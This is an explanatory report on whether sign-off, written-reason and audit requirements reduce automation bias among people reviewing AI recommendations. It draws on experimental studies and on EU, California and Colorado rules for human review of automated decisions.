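# Do sign-off and documentation requirements reduce automation bias in AI-assisted decisions?

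## What is automation bias, and what counts as sign-off or documentation?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it now matters wherever people use AI recommendations to decide, for example, whether a scan shows cancer, a bank should lend, or a public agency should pay a benefit. Many laws and company policies require a named person to review, approve or document such decisions. Their purposes include leaving a record for appeals, establishing who is to blame, and stopping people from accepting bad recommendations. Whether they achieve that last aim may depend a good deal on what exactly the person has to do.

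Sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person that is required before a recommendation can take effect. A documentation requirement is a duty to record how or why someone reached a decision, either every time or only in certain cases.

### Commission errors and omission errors

Suppose a benefits officer uses an AI system that reads each claim file and recommends paying or refusing. The system recommends refusing one claim because the claimant's income last month was over the limit. The file also holds a letter from the employer explaining that the extra money was back pay, which the agency's rules do not count. If the officer refuses the claim, that is a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation although better information was available. Some pages into the next file, the claimant mentions that she cares for a disabled son, which would entitle her to a supplement.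 The system does not flag this, and the officer, who has come to rely on the flags when reading files, misses it. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

Romeo and Conti (2025) use much the same definitions in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. They also note a long-running disagreement over whether automation bias differs from "complacency", meaning slack monitoring of a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. The question of sign-off doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement.

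It matters more whether the contradicting information was accessible. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error counts as automation bias only if a person with the expertise of that role could have recognised the evidence against the recommendation. If the employer's letter sat in another department's archive, or the officer had forty seconds per file, the refusal would still be wrong, but the cause would be the filing system or the workload, and requiring a signature would not fix either problem.

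The same paper distinguishes people who defer to a tool to protect themselves from those who overtrust it. It cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the professional risk attached to a decision.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias proper into a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the officer never opens the employer's letter. In the strong form, the officer reads the letter and sees that it contradicts the system, but refuses the claim anyway because they think the system is probably right. Requiring people to open the file could therefore reduce the weak form without affecting the strong one.

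### The NASA flight-task experiment

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on a programme of experiments, clearly demonstrates both errors. In the first study, 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid, a message panel that announced these events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid gave no message for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

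Both groups faced the same six unannounced events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average; participants without it missed 0.18. So the events were easy to catch, and people caught nearly all of them when they had no aid to lean on. On the six wrong instructions, participants with the aid followed 3.92 on average, although a glance at the instruments would have shown each one to be wrong. Only one participant followed none. (There is no comparison figure here, since people without an aid have no instruction to follow.)

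The group with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, it raised the average from 71.85 correct to 83.03. On the other twelve, by subtraction, the average was about 5.6 correct with the aid and 11.8 without. If those rates held for a less reliable one, the overall benefit would disappear once the aid failed on roughly one event in five.

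This trade-off is the main difficulty for any remedy. If people had trusted the aid less across the board, they would have kept some of the six or so correct responses they lost by using it, but missed some of the eleven they gained. A good remedy has to improve discrimination, the ability to accept sound recommendations and reject flawed ones. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the machine does not measure that ability.

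Participants guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so they were not simply credulous. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This finding makes sign-off look promising, because a rule that makes a named person responsible might counter that off-loading. The support is weak, though, because the correlations rest on 39 students who filled in the questionnaire after the task, and anyone who had relied on the aid, for whatever reason, might well have described it that way.

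### The same errors with recent AI systems

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a similar experiment with a modern chatbot. They gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. One group worked alone, and the other could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People working alone got 45.8% right, while those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong.

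When people did consult a wrong assistant, they took its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the assistant's influence, since many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is the fairer measure. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Solving puzzles differs from reviewing case files, and participants had little at stake. But in a later experiment Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told participants after each puzzle whether they had got it right, and the wrong assistant still lowered accuracy.

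Professionals make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The drop is an example of omission error, though the study was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI mistakes.

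*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of commission errors with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice had errors planted in half the cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice.

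Feedback seems to help people a great deal in telling good AI advice from bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, so people could not tell the two apart. The benefits officer's situation is much closer to the one without feedback, because the officer hears nothing back when a wrongly refused claimant does not appeal.

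However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants in an identification task rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This was true both of people at the United States Military Academy and of members of the general public. In a workplace where reviewers behave this way, a rule that made them warier could easily do net harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Of these, sign-off rules are meant to change accountability.

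### Five different requirements

People use "human sign-off" to mean at least five arrangements, which place different demands on the benefits officer handling the back-pay case.

The simplest form of sign-off is a bare signature. When the officer clicks "approve", the agency records only a name and a time, so it can trace the decision to that officer later. The click takes the same effort and leaves the same record whether or not the officer has opened the employer's letter.

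The agency might instead require a written reason for every decision, whether the officer pays or refuses and whether or not the system agrees. The officer may check the file to write the reason and may find the letter, or may just copy the system's own ground, "income over limit". Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who privately thinks an applicant is creditworthy and knows that the AI scoring system's data includes too few people with irregular income. The loan officer still defers to the system's high-risk label, and gives a generally good experience with the system as the reason. The record is complete and honest, but the decision is still biased. A narrower question, such as "which document confirms the income figure?", would be harder to answer without checking the file.

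A third version requires a reason only for overrides, when a reviewer rejects or changes a recommendation. This appeals to managers because overrides are unusual, some are mistakes, and there are fewer notes to read than if every decision needed one. But it adds work only when the officer disagrees with the recommendation. The officer can wrongly refuse the claim with one click, but must write a justification to pay it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when correcting took extra effort. An agency could instead require reasons only when an officer agrees with a refusal, so that the extra work comes with accepting the recommendation.

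Approval by a second person means a supervisor must also approve the refusal before it takes effect. This adds a second check if the supervisor opens the file. If the supervisor's screen shows only the recommendation and the officer's approval, the supervisor sees two matching opinions, but the officer may have simply copied the recommendation. Human advice is no safer. In an experiment Sánchez reports, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The officer and supervisor may also each leave the checking to the other, and in Skitka's second experiment, crews of two made no fewer errors than people working alone.

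The last arrangement is an announced chance of later questioning or audit. The agency tells its officers that every month an auditor will pull some of their decisions and ask them to explain what they did. The officers see the same screen and have no box to fill in, but they now expect that they may have to explain a decision later. The announcement matters because a secret audit cannot make an officer more careful beforehand, even if it later finds and corrects the wrongly refused claim.

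Real procedures combine these. For example, an approval button with a comment box and an audit of one in fifty decisions contains three of the five. If errors fall after an agency introduces all three together, the fall alone cannot show which one was responsible. It could be the audit, or it could equally be the comment box, because it slowed everyone down.

### Accountability and responsibility

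Responsibility concerns whose job a decision is. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish. A signature makes the benefits officer responsible for the refusal, at least on paper, but it creates accountability only if the officer expects someone to ask about it later. In an office where nobody ever has, signing a refusal may feel much the same as leaving it unsigned. A person can also be accountable for a decision without being responsible for it. For example, the head of the agency may have to explain to a parliamentary committee a refusal that she never saw and could not have prevented.

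People may not feel responsible for a decision even when it is part of their job description or they expect to be questioned about it. Skitka's questionnaire items about off-loading tried to measure this feeling. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers that used an airline-type flight simulator, pilots whom the experimenters held accountable did not perform significantly differently from the others, but pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more.

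A signature prevents the wrong refusal only if the officer expects questions, cares enough about them to open the file, recognises what the employer's letter means, and is willing to go against the system because of it. An officer with the strong form of automation bias reads the letter and still refuses the claim.

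## What do laws and governance frameworks require of human reviewers, and on what evidence?

Lawmakers who want reviewers to catch wrong recommendations could regulate any of those steps. For example, they could require the officer to open the file or require someone to ask questions afterwards. The European Union, California and Colorado regulate different steps, and none seems to have based its choice on evidence that reviewers would then catch more errors.

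### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". A decision can fall outside that wording if a person is involved, but it is unclear how much the person has to do. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made a given decision. An organisation might therefore hope to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve".

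In its *SCHUFA* ruling, which concerned a loan, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even where a person had full power to decide otherwise. If a benefits officer's refusals almost always follow an automated system, they may legally count as automated decisions even if the officer signs them. The ruling gives agencies a reason to avoid rubber-stamping, but it doesn't specify how an officer should review a file.

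The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expected to be 5–15% of those on the EU market. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU law that names a cognitive bias. (The EU has since delayed the Act, leaving insurers with what Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, describes as a 16-month runway to prepare.)

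People who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training, though the training may have helped somewhat. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue for a stricter reading that requires providers to take measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Until a court or a technical standard settles the point, the weaker reading is easier to follow.

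The duty also falls on the provider, which controls few of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to factors including tiredness, workload, training, screen design and the reviewer's accountability for outcomes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the benefits agency decides how many files an officer handles in a day and whether anyone asks about them later. Article 26(2) requires the agency, as the "deployer" of the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the awareness duty into that Article, to the extent that the deployer controls the causes.

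Article 14 is also one-sided, since automation bias is the only bias it names. People sometimes trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate, and a reviewer warned only about automation bias might reject sound recommendations more often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that EU lawmakers may have accepted this risk, preferring occasional human error to a transfer of power to machines. The errors would harm the deployer and the people whose claims or applications were wrongly decided.

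A provider can also avoid Article 14 by deciding for itself that a system in a sensitive field poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. One permitted ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". But the experiments in the previous section found that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway the person making it. The exemption relies on a degree of independence in the reviewer that Article 14 treats as doubtful.

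### California

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is narrower and more concrete, covering decisions to discipline or dismiss employees from 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, gives the enacted text, under which an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

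This requires more than a signature, because the reviewer has to look at some information, but that information can be the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker for low output, but the worker's scanner had been broken for two days. A manager who opens the scan log will see the same low numbers and can truthfully report that they support the recommendation. The shift supervisor would probably mention the broken scanner in an interview. The Act lists witness interviews and personnel files among the sources a reviewer may use, but does not require any of them.

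The press releases soften in a similar way. In February, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) promised "independent verification". By the time the bill passed, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) described only "verification". The word "corroborate" may also matter in practice, because a manager told to corroborate a recommendation looks for support for it, when looking for problems would be more useful.

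The manager does not have to write down a reason. The employee receives a notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, but the employer could use the same two sentences every time. In a legal dispute over the review, the employer has to show either that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. A careful employer will therefore probably keep some record, although the penalty is only $500 per violation. The Act does not define "primarily", so an employer can also argue that the score was only one of several factors.

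Lawmakers also weakened the worker's position as they revised the bill. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an early draft entitled workers to a copy of the past 12 months of their own data and allowed them to sue for damages. Under the final Act, they can ask for a description of the data, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The warehouse worker might have spotted two days of missing scans in the raw data but may well overlook them in a description, which makes it less likely that anyone will question the manager.

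### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, gives the most demanding description of a reviewer. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending, housing and public benefits. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who is trained for the task, has the authority to override the decision, considers "relevant, available primary evidence" and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors that produced it.

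In the back-pay case, considering the primary evidence would mean reading the employer's letter. Doing so addresses the weak form of automation bias, and the clause about not defaulting roughly rules out the strong form.

However, a company has to carry out this review only after a decision has led to an adverse outcome, only if the person affected asks for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors that bear on what is reasonable, including the cost of a review, the potential harm to the consumer and whether the company has qualified staff. The documentation requirement here applies to companies that decline a review, which must support their refusal with specific evidence.

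The reviewer will see only some of the errors, because the affected person has to request a review. Someone who wrongly receives a loan will not request one, and neither will a claimant who never learns that she was entitled to a supplement.

The rules the Colorado Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 also affect the original decision-maker. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruiting, quotes them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that an AI tool's score, ranking or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The presumption determines whether the Act's duties apply, including notifying applicants and providing a review on request. It does not mean that the decision was wrong or unfair.

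An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information", apart from the tool's output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do it. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews every candidate and reads their work samples but also looks at the AI scores. The presumption still applies to this manager, who can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

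Under Article 22, adding a person can take a decision outside the rule, but the Colorado Act has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). An employer gains nothing from a token reviewer but could benefit from a real review with notes to prove it. Staney cannot recall anyone, in 20 years in the industry, asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate. However, the employer can also accept the presumption, send the notices and let managers decide as they did before. Only employers that want to avoid the Act's other duties are therefore under pressure to check carefully.

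The rules also cover tools that filter or narrow information before a person sees it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). This matters for omission errors because a manager who carefully reviews a shortlist of ten cannot notice a good applicant the tool left off.

Employers may offer as evidence a decision that was inconsistent with the tool's output, which could backfire. An employer that expects scrutiny might want some disagreement on file, and the easiest way for managers to supply it is to reject a few recommendations, whether or not they are sound. The October draft encouraged disagreement more strongly, since it applied the presumption only where the decision matched the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). In the adopted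 wording, as Staney quotes it, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports uncertainty among participants in the October hearing over whether to judge a review on request by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Changed outcomes are easier to count but are a poor guide, because a good reviewer of a mostly accurate system will usually agree with it. Under the adopted rules, the company must complete the review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it.

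These requirements may not take effect on time. The rules become final 20 days after publication, and xAI has challenged the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that if xAI files a motion, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on it. Even then, enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, most companies will get 60 days to correct a violation, and the Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

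### How the rules compare with the five arrangements

The table compares these provisions with the five arrangements from the previous section. It includes Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which provides for confirmation by two people.

| Provision | What someone has to do | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, in a way the Article leaves open | None |
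| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | None |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirm the result, as one of two people | Approval by a second person |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate the decision before the employer disciplines or dismisses | Sign-off with a compulsory check |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Reconsider an adverse decision if the person affected asks | A chance of later review, by a second person where the company appoints one |
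| Colorado's November rules | Keep evidence of independent analysis, if the employer wants to rebut the presumption | A record of how each decision was made, but voluntary |

California's Act comes closest to strict sign-off because the employer may not act on the output until a person has backed it. Colorado's review on request resembles an announced audit in which the rejected applicant chooses the case. It may encourage less care from the original decision-maker than an audit would, because the reviewer can reconsider the decision without asking that person to explain it.

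None of these provisions requires reviewers to give written reasons either for every decision or only for overrides. The Colorado General Assembly requires companies to keep records for three years, but its examples are software version numbers, change logs and notes on "material mitigation changes". Requiring reasons only for overrides is the arrangement most likely to push reviewers towards agreement. Where reviewers face that rule, it probably comes from their employer.

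Non-binding frameworks also tend to leave the details open. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services, including guidance with no statutory force. Both the UK and EU documents call for testing and oversight, but they leave public bodies and providers to make important choices about how to measure performance and what level is acceptable.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates how much those choices can matter. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable configurations of the model. Their accuracy was almost identical, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to each configuration, referring any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human. The share of answers referred would have ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the configuration.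 Two agencies could therefore follow the same guidance on reviewing uncertain outputs, yet one might refer almost no answers to its staff while the other referred many.

All eight configurations also gave the same answer as one another on 191 questions where the human coders gave a different one. A reviewer who tried to corroborate one of those answers by rerunning the model with a different prompt would probably have received the same wrong answer.

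### What evidence lawmakers relied on

Laux and Ruschemeier searched the AI Act's legislative history for why the Act names automation bias and found very little explanation. The Commission's April 2021 draft already contained the reference. The fullest explanation is in an opinion by the European Parliament, which warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and referred to what "experiments have shown".

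According to the Parliament, the experiments had shown that AI designed for a supporting role can end up with more autonomy than intended, while people lose opportunities to practise their skills. This is evidence that the problem exists, but not that awareness or oversight solves it. In the same passage, the Parliament concedes that keeping a human in the loop as a corrective "is not feasible in all cases". The final Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons, no longer contain the warning.

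The American texts offer less evidence. The Colorado statute cites no study of human review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which opened its consultation in August, invited comments on when an AI output materially influences a decision, a question about the Act's scope. Anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In late October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the Department had provided no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber had an obvious interest in saying so, and the cost study it demanded would not have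 shown whether reviews improve decisions.

The only finding in California's enacted text is that the matter is one of statewide concern, which was included so that the Act would apply to cities with their own charters. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators, refers to "major transparency and fairness concerns" about automated decisions. Those are good reasons to regulate, but they don't show whether a manager who has to corroborate a dismissal will notice a problem such as a broken scanner.

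Legislatures often act before anyone has run a trial, so it would be unfair to single out AI law for this. There is also a respectable case for leaving the details to the agencies and companies that do the work. Yorke draws on a tradition of regulation that does so because they may know their own tasks better than a legislator can. But someone then has to check whether their controls work.

### Prescriptive rules and tested interventions

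The provisions above assign duties, and a regulator judges them by whether people comply. A tested intervention, by contrast, comes with a claim about how some outcome differs with and without it.

Suppose a benefits agency requires officers to read the primary evidence before confirming a refusal. If an inspector finds that officers opened the documents in 98% of cases, the agency passes. To test whether the rule reduces errors, the agency would have to compare how many claims officers wrongly refuse and wrongly pay with the rule and without it. The agency could reach full compliance without affecting errors, for example if officers open each document for only two seconds. The rule could also reduce errors despite inconsistent compliance, if officers tend to follow it in the difficult cases.

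Colorado's reporting duties are prescriptive. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many enforcement actions the office has brought and completed, how many companies received time to correct violations, and how many missed the deadline. None of these figures would measure whether reviewers caught wrong recommendations. The state could have asked companies how often a review on request reversed the original decision, and in which direction. Those data would still be incomplete evidence, because a reversal can itself be a mistake.

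The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review includes the condition that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". A review in which the reviewer defers automatically therefore does not count as meaningful, which makes the claim that meaningful human review reduces automation bias partly true by definition. The condition is sensible because it gives the attorney general something to enforce. The empirical question is how often the reviewers whom companies appoint and train meet the definition.

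That is hard to establish in a particular case, because the officer's approval looks the same whether or not they read the letter before agreeing with the system. Laux and Ruschemeier, writing about the AI Act, point out that a single decision will rarely reveal automation bias. They expect courts to rely on psychologists as expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of review and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Approving a forty-page file in four seconds would suggest inattention, but a ten-minute approval would prove little either way, since the officer may have spent that time on something else.

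Sometimes people also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer's reviewer may judge the selection fair because the numbers are so small, and EU non-discrimination law may lead to yet another conclusion. If the reviewer lets the selection stand, it is unclear whether that is automation bias or good judgement. The benefits case is easier because the agency's rules specify how to treat back pay.

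Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the AI Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. They also raise the more ambitious possibility of testing each oversight arrangement empirically before relying on it, but they expect little interest from lawmakers because of the cost. Cost may be a good reason not to test all high-risk systems at once, but it is a weaker objection to testing a few common arrangements and letting everyone else use the results.

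### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. According to Yorke's summary, his argument starts from the point that the policies often rely on assumptions about what reviewers can do, and that these assumptions need empirical support.

For example, a benefits agency might want to use a system that makes a worrying number of mistakes. When critics object, the agency replies that an officer will have to approve every refusal, which makes the objection much less persuasive. If the officer then approves nearly all of them, the agency has gained permission to use the system but claimants have gained very little protection, and people are no longer discussing whether the system was good enough to use.

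How damaging this is depends on how poorly reviewers perform and on what the agency would have done without an oversight rule. The experiments so far give grounds for concern about reviewers' performance, especially the breast-screening study. If the agency would have dropped the system, a weak rule does harm by letting it through. But if the agency would have let the system refuse claims with no officer involved, even a distracted reviewer might catch some errors that would otherwise have reached claimants. Green's argument is therefore strongest for systems that an agency could not defend politically without a human reviewer, and much weaker for those it would have introduced anyway.

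A related worry is that the officer, whose name is on the record, will be blamed when the refusal turns out to be wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human nearest to a failure can absorb blame that would otherwise reach the organisation or the system's developer. This seems particularly unjust to an officer who had forty seconds per file. It can also leave the cause in place, because the agency reprimands the officer without changing the system or the time allowed for each file.

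The American statutes guard against part of this. When someone in Colorado sues for unlawful discrimination over an AI-influenced decision, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to their share in the violation. Colorado's law also voids, in most cases, contract clauses that shift one party's liability for its own conduct onto the other, and it rules out using an automated system as an excuse. California's penalties fall on the employer. Neither law is designed to hold the individual reviewer liable. However, an employer can still internally blame the manager who corroborated the output, and a record of who approved what makes that easier.

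The survey of Canadian judges and lawyers suggests that blame might also change what reviewers do. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame alone, while one who follows it can point to the recommendation.

### Other reasons to require a name

Defenders of sign-off can reply that it has purposes besides preventing automation bias: assigning liability, supporting appeals and giving decisions legitimacy. It could serve all three without making any reviewer more careful.

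Appeal is the clearest case. If the claimant with the back pay asks for a review and a second officer reads the letter, she gets her money, though the first officer may go on deferring to the system as before. The review has corrected an error without preventing any, but that still matters a good deal to her. Even a poor written reason can help here. Unlike a signature alone, "Income over limit" lets the claimant know which point to contest, whether or not the officer copied it from the system.

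When liability is at issue, a recorded name makes it easier to reconstruct what happened and harder for an organisation to claim that nobody took the decision. California's rule that the employer must prove its compliance works this way, and a court can apply it whether or not the manager was good at spotting errors.

The legitimacy argument holds that people are entitled to have a person answer for a decision that takes away their job or income. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that legal proceedings have no standard outside the procedure for judging whether an outcome is correct, so who decides and how matters in itself. This is a good reason to want a human judge even if a machine had a lower error rate. The reason is weaker for a benefits officer applying an income limit, where there is a right answer. The legitimacy argument also depends on the officer having considered the case, because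 a claimant who accepts a refusal on being told "a human reviewed your claim" has been misled if the human only clicked a button.

These purposes can justify much of what California and Colorado require, so a legislature could keep the requirements even if trials found no effect on errors. The same purposes do much less to justify Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, which is meant to address automation bias and doesn't require that claimants be told who is responsible for a decision or the reasons for it, which they would need for an appeal.

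## Why might having to answer for a decision change how people treat a recommendation?

Sign-off prevents a wrong refusal only if it changes what the officer does before signing. The usual argument is that people think harder about a decision when they expect to explain it. Psychologists have been testing that idea for more than forty years, mostly without AI, and it seems to hold only under fairly specific conditions.

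Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. They argue that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how the person reached the decision.

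Few workplaces meet all of these conditions. Tetlock said in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*). Hall (2015) lists harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and worse performance evaluations.

### Timing and the audience's views

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested two of the conditions together in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on four controversial issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected to remain anonymous. The rest expected to defend their opinions on tape to another participant. The experimenters told some of them that this person was liberal, told others that the person was conservative, and gave the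 remainder no description. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half afterwards.

Two scorers then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A response that only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while one that weighed disgust at some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

Among people who wrote before taking a position, the average was 1.56 for those who were anonymous and 2.05 for those facing an audience with unknown views. Those facing a liberal or conservative audience averaged only 1.66 and 1.76, respectively. The effect reversed among people who had already taken a position, with averages of 1.64 for those who were anonymous and 1.39 for those facing an audience with unknown views. They collected arguments for their own side, which the researchers call defensive bolstering.

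The experiment measured how people thought, but it cannot show whether they decided better, because these issues have no right answers. Even 2.05 is near the bottom of the scale. Still, the reversal matters for the design of sign-off forms. If a form asks for a reason only after a benefits officer clicks "refuse", the officer has already taken a position. The officer might think more if the form asked about the evidence first.

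### When the audience is the organisation that bought the AI

Participants in the same experiment who knew their audience's views also shifted towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, anonymous participants averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49 and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. The shift appeared only among people who had written out their thoughts before stating a position. They seem to have partly persuaded themselves of the audience's view, so they were probably not just flattering the audience. An officer who does the same may come to believe that the system's refusal is right, and will then give an auditor honest reasons for it.

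The officer usually answers to the agency that bought the system. The agency has spent money on it, may have promised savings, and presumably expects officers to follow it most of the time. The officer can infer this without being told. Agreeing with the system is the obvious way to please the agency, and it takes the least work.

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) see a general problem with applying laboratory results on accountability to organisations. In most experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators considered good procedure, so they looked for an approach they could defend to anyone. Employees generally know what their organisation accepts, so accountability may encourage them to follow accepted practice even when it is poor.

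*Do the Right Thing*, a simulated-meeting experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, also found that accountability sometimes led participants to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

An algorithm's advice may also be easier to defend than a personal opinion. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, had people estimate a house's value, either to decide whether to sell the house or to report the value on a loan application, which was meant to create more pressure to justify the figure. When participants saw no accuracy rate for their adviser, they relied on an algorithm more for the application than for the sale. In a follow-up, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to a human adviser more strongly than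 people whose goal was to be accurate did.

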